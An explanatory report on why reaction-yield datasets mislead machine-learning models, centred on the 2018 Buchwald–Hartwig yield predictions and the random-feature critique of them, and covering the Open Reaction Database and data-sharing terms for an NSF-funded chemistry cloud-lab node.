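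A second problem is that patents often leave out reagents or conditions. The usual text notation for molecules also causes confusion, because it allows several ways of writing sodium hydroxide and can make two different palladium catalysts look like duplicates.

Voinarovska and colleagues measured how much yields in large databases differed when the same reaction appeared more than once, and found a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. They concluded that no general model trained on such data could have a typical error below 16 points. This figure is better treated as a rough estimate than a strict limit, because they had excluded yields of zero, which narrows the spread, and pairs that agreed to within one point, which widens it.

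The third problem is that chemists keep choosing the same reactions and conditions. Five types of reaction account for two-thirds of the reactions used in the pharmaceutical industry, according to *U-M Researchers to Develop Open-Access Molecular Reaction Data* (Bailey, 2022). A model trained on the resulting data may learn what is popular instead of what works. *Predictive chemistry*, a review, cites evidence that literature data can be so noisy and biased that a model does no better than recommending the most popular conditions.

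Models that predict reaction yields can do much worse on data from laboratory notebooks or the literature than on the Buchwald–Hartwig data from Doyle's group and Merck. One measure of their performance is R², the share of the variation in yields that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A model called YieldGNN scored 0.957 on the Buchwald–Hartwig data but 0.049 on reactions from AstraZeneca's notebooks. The notebook set contained only 750 reactions, so its size may explain part of the drop. But *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields* reports a similar gap with more than 41,000 amide couplings from the literature. The best score on those was lower than the worst score on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, which was 0.474.

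These comparisons make systematic data look very good. They also flatter it, as a dispute over that same Buchwald–Hartwig dataset showed.

### The 2018 yield predictions

Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues generated their own data for *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018) instead of collecting it from the literature. Buchwald–Hartwig couplings often perform poorly when a substrate contains an isoxazole, a five-membered ring with a bond between nitrogen and oxygen. Making hundreds of such substrates would have taken too long, so the team added isoxazoles to the reaction as separate molecules and measured how much they interfered.

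The team tested every combination of 15 aryl halides, 4 ligands, 3 bases and 23 of these additives, 4,140 reactions in all. With controls, these filled three 1,536-well plates. The team used software to describe each reaction by 120 calculated properties of its ingredients, such as the charge on particular atoms. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 70% of the reactions and used it to predict the yields of the rest. Its typical error was 7.8 percentage points, with an R² of 0.92. In a harder test, they trained the model on reactions with 15 of the additives and used it to predict yields with the other 8. The error rose to 11.3 points and R² fell to 0.83.

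Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco then replaced the chemical properties with random numbers. The typical error barely changed, at 7.9 points, and R² was 0.91. In their *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"* (2018), they argued that the experiment could not distinguish a model that used chemistry from one that did not.

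Random numbers worked because they identified each chemical. Each additive appeared in 180 combinations, about 126 of which were in the training data, so the model could learn, without any information about structure, that additive 12 usually lowered the yield. Even with an unfamiliar additive, the model could make a reasonable prediction from what it had learned about the aryl halide, ligand and base.

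In UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Keiser said that chemical properties might well affect the outcome, but that the study had failed to prove it. Doyle's team replied that its model did use chemical information. *Response to Comment* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the model significantly outperformed the random-number models on molecules outside its training data.

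Three years later, Doyle's group published a tougher test of its own work in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). The group removed one additive at a time, trained the model on all the others and predicted the yields with the missing one. The typical error ranged from 5 to 25 points, depending on the additive. Describing the chemicals by their properties instead of by random numbers improved the predictions by only 2–6%, which the group considered too little to make the model more useful. On a second dataset, in which fluorine replaced an alcohol group in each of 37 alcohols, no model clearly beat the average yield of the other alcohols under the same conditions.

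Chuang and Keiser were therefore right that the original test had made the model look more useful than it was. But the small improvement was real, and it led to a chemical hypothesis that the group could test. The most informative property concerned one carbon atom in the isoxazole ring. Additives with a hydrogen atom on that carbon tended to poison the reaction, so the group suspected that palladium was rearranging them into something harmful. Adding the expected product of one such rearrangement to a fresh reaction severely reduced the yield.

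Many later researchers nevertheless kept using the easy random split, on which R² eventually reached 0.974. When Haywood and colleagues left out whole additives, their errors were 17 to 23 points, much larger than in the original paper. In August 2026, *RxnCLF* still used the dataset as a standard benchmark. It warned that such public datasets cover a narrow, well-controlled part of chemistry and that company data are broader and noisier.

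*Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (2026) turns the data into 100 questions for language models. Each question gives a recipe, changes one ingredient and asks for the new yield. In one version, the researchers also supply a false yield for the original recipe without warning the model. This should show how much the model relies on that number, a purpose similar to that of Chuang and Keiser's random numbers.

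Chemical properties can matter more when a model makes predictions for less familiar molecules. Souza and colleagues found them crucial for predicting how their nickel reaction would perform with aryl bromides outside the training set. The Chemistry Node's partners should report a model's errors on molecules entirely absent from its training data, alongside the errors of a random-number model and a simple average. Doyle, who directs the node's quality control, has argued for this standard.

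### The Open Reaction Database

The dataset from the 2018 experiment now exists in several sizes. The original paper reports 4,608 reactions, a public database lists 4,312, Żurański and colleagues used 3,955, and *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* uses 3,600. Some of the cuts are well explained, such as the removal of controls and of one additive. But two groups that report results on "the Buchwald–Hartwig dataset" may not have used the same reactions.

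That public database is the Open Reaction Database, which Kearnes, Maser and colleagues (2021) introduced as a free format and repository for reaction data. Doyle co-wrote the paper and now sits on the database's governing committee. Each entry records the ingredients, conditions and outcome of one single-step organic reaction. It can also include measurements taken over time, analytical data and notes on how the chemist did the work.

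The format records more detail than a typical methods section. In an example from *Management of Reaction Data with the Open Reaction Database* (Deadman, 2026), the temperature entry gives a setting of 80 °C, a precision of 5 °C and the type of heater, a dry aluminum plate. For a 96-well plate, the chemist fills in one template instead of 96 separate entries, and software combines it with a spreadsheet of what changed from well to well.

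The Open Reaction Database reports that it holds more than 2 million reactions, but most come from US patents and have the weaknesses described above. In 2023, Voinarovska and colleagues listed a patent set of about 1.7 million reactions and 17 other downloadable datasets with yields. Those 17 contained about 18,000 reactions, roughly 1% of the combined total, and more than half came from two experiments. The Chemistry Node could noticeably expand that part of the database, since 189 plates of 96 reactions each would double the 2023 figure.

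To attract more data, the database is offering $300 vouchers for eligible datasets it accepts in 2026. A voucher may persuade a student to format a finished dataset, but it would not pay for many new experiments.

A larger gap is that the format has structured fields only for the most important aspects of a reaction. Other details can go in as free text, which software can't easily compare. Several of the problems in earlier sections came from such details, so the node will need an agreed way to record them.

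| What to record for each well | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Supplier, batch and storage of every ingredient | Nobody can trace an effect to an impurity or absorbed water |
| Order, timing and mixing of each addition | A badly mixed well looks like a failed reaction |
| Position on the plate, with measured temperature and light | A good ligand in a dim corner looks mediocre |
| Delay between stopping the reaction and measuring it | Decomposition in the sample looks like a low yield |
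| Raw chromatogram and calibration constant | Nobody can check or recalculate the yield |
| Kind of failure, if any | A jammed robot teaches the model false chemistry |
| Who or what chose the experiment, and why | The data seem to be a fair sample when they are not |

The last row matters because a closed loop produces clustered data, much as the literature does. An algorithm that optimizes for high yields soon stops testing poor conditions, so its data will contain many similar successes. This helps the user who wants a better yield but makes the results less useful for training a model later. The node could reduce the problem by filling 8 of the 96 wells on each plate (about 8%) with randomly chosen conditions and labeling those wells as random. A search of five plates would then include 40 unbiased results.

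### What NSF and Astera ask for

NSF's call requires the nodes to share data with one another "from the very beginning", including calibration data, environmental data such as room conditions, operational data and metadata. The nodes must report each experiment's methods, quality control and data analysis in detail, so that others can audit and reproduce it. NSF also expects the nodes to run pilot projects on the reproducibility of their methods and to analyze failures.

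These terms are strict about sharing data within the network but vaguer about releasing it to the public. The nodes must develop open standards for publishing data, and their staff must help users who want to publish, but the call sets no deadline for releasing results outside the network.

Moss, of the Astera Institute, wants researchers to release well-organized data and metadata quickly, as results in their own right. He criticizes the habit of treating data as a by-product to be released only after an embargo and a journal article. Astera is building its own publishing platform, The Stacks, partly for this purpose. Astera will also help standardize metadata, data and AI across the cloud laboratory network.

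If Astera divided its contribution of up to $20 million evenly, each node would receive up to $1 million over four years. But NSF says Astera will work on open science with "selected teams", and neither organization has announced whether the Chemistry Node is one of them.

Automation removes some human variation and makes record-keeping easier, but a robot can repeat the same mistake in every well, as happened in the poorly mixed 1,536-well plates. Moss's claim that automated experiments in controlled environments are inherently more reproducible is therefore only partly true.

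Early release can also harm users. A professor at a small college might spend a year on one reaction, and if her data appear the next day, a larger group could finish the work first. A short, fixed delay, such as six months after the last plate, would protect her and still make the results public. The node could release calibration data and control experiments immediately, since they reveal nothing about her project.

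### Standards from Stanford and North Carolina

A Stanford team led by Mark Musen won $20 million for GEMSTONE, which will develop shared standards for all 20 groups and so affect how the Chemistry Node records its work. Hadhazy (2026) reports in *Stanford Medicine researchers awarded $20 million for AI-guided research facilities* that the team wants to translate procedures written for people into steps that machines can follow. Musen's example of the difficulty is "stir thoroughly", which gives neither a speed nor a time.

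GEMSTONE mainly covers instructions, while the Open Reaction Database mainly covers what happened. The node needs both because a robot doesn't always do what it is instructed to do. If the protocol calls for stirring at 500 revolutions per minute and the motor reaches only 300, the record should contain both numbers.

NC State says its SPEED node will start with catalysts, semiconductors and light-driven catalysts, so it and the Scripps node may well study similar reactions. One of SPEED's leaders, Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, serves with Doyle on the Open Reaction Database's governing committee. The database's format is therefore an obvious choice for both nodes, although neither has announced that it will use it. If each node created its own format, chemists would have to reconcile the two later, probably after some details had been lost.

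### Open data and a company's software

The node will combine Sunthetics' proprietary algorithms with the open-source tools that UCLA expects Doyle to use. The Open Reaction Database licenses its tools so that even commercial software companies can reuse them. The partners have not announced whether the code for the node's web interface will be open.

Chemistry results found with a proprietary optimizer can still be reproduced. If the optimizer recommends a ligand and the yield rises to 80%, any chemist with the recipe can check the result without knowing how the program chose it. But other researchers could not rerun the search or find out why the program left part of the search space untested. The node could solve much of this by publishing the allowed conditions, every recommendation in order, the software version and any changes people made.

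The terms for the data matter more than those for the code. The partners have not published a data license or said whether Sunthetics may train its commercial models on users' results. The company would gain a considerable advantage if it could use data that its competitors couldn't see. If everyone receives the same data at the same time, that advantage largely disappears, and the company can still earn money from better software.

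This arrangement has a precedent in Timothy Cernak's laboratory at the University of Michigan, which received $3 million in 2022 to produce data on 250,000 reactions and software for running such experiments. Bailey reports that the data would be free to everyone and the software free to academics, while companies would need a license. The Chemistry Node could adopt similar terms for academic work.

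Companies that use the node may refuse to share anything. The Open Reaction Database allows organizations to keep data in its format in private repositories and release it later if they choose. The node could still require these companies to share data from control wells and instrument calibration, which would help other users judge how well the robots work without revealing a company's molecules.

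### A test across laboratories

*Transfer learning for a foundational chemistry model* notes that the 2018 data could not show whether yields carry over between laboratories, because they all came from one. The Chemistry Node has an unusual opportunity to find out, because UCLA has robots from the same manufacturer, and NC State has a different system and an obligation to collaborate.

The team in La Jolla could start with 24 sets of conditions for one nickel reaction, including some that failed, and run each in four wells of a 96-well plate. Running a second plate on another day, with the positions shuffled, would measure repeatability. The team would then send UCLA and NC State only the digital record. If the chemists there had to ask how long to stir, the team would know that the record lacked that information. Each laboratory should buy its own chemicals for one plate and use a shared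 batch for another, to separate the effect of the chemicals from that of the equipment.

Suppose yields from repeats within one laboratory have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 8. A single result from a new laboratory would then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5 points. If every yield is 8 points lower at NC State than in La Jolla, the best ligand is the same in both laboratories. But if some ligands give higher yields at NC State and others give lower ones, a chemist there who follows the La Jolla ranking may choose the wrong ligand. The laboratories should therefore compare the rankings as well as the yields.

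Testing whether a model trained in La Jolla can predict results elsewhere is harder. NC State would need to use substrates and ligands that were not in the training data, since a model that identifies chemicals only by random numbers could do well on familiar ones. The partners should publish the predictions before NC State runs the plates. The data would pass if the model clearly beat both the random-number version and a simple average, with an error not much larger than the normal disagreement between the laboratories.

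The first part, with two plates at each site, would take about two days of robot time at the earlier estimate of 21 hours per cycle. The work would also fit the reproducibility pilots that NSF expects. The partners should then ask a chemist at a college without robots to make a few of the products by hand, because most people who use the node's recipes will work that way.
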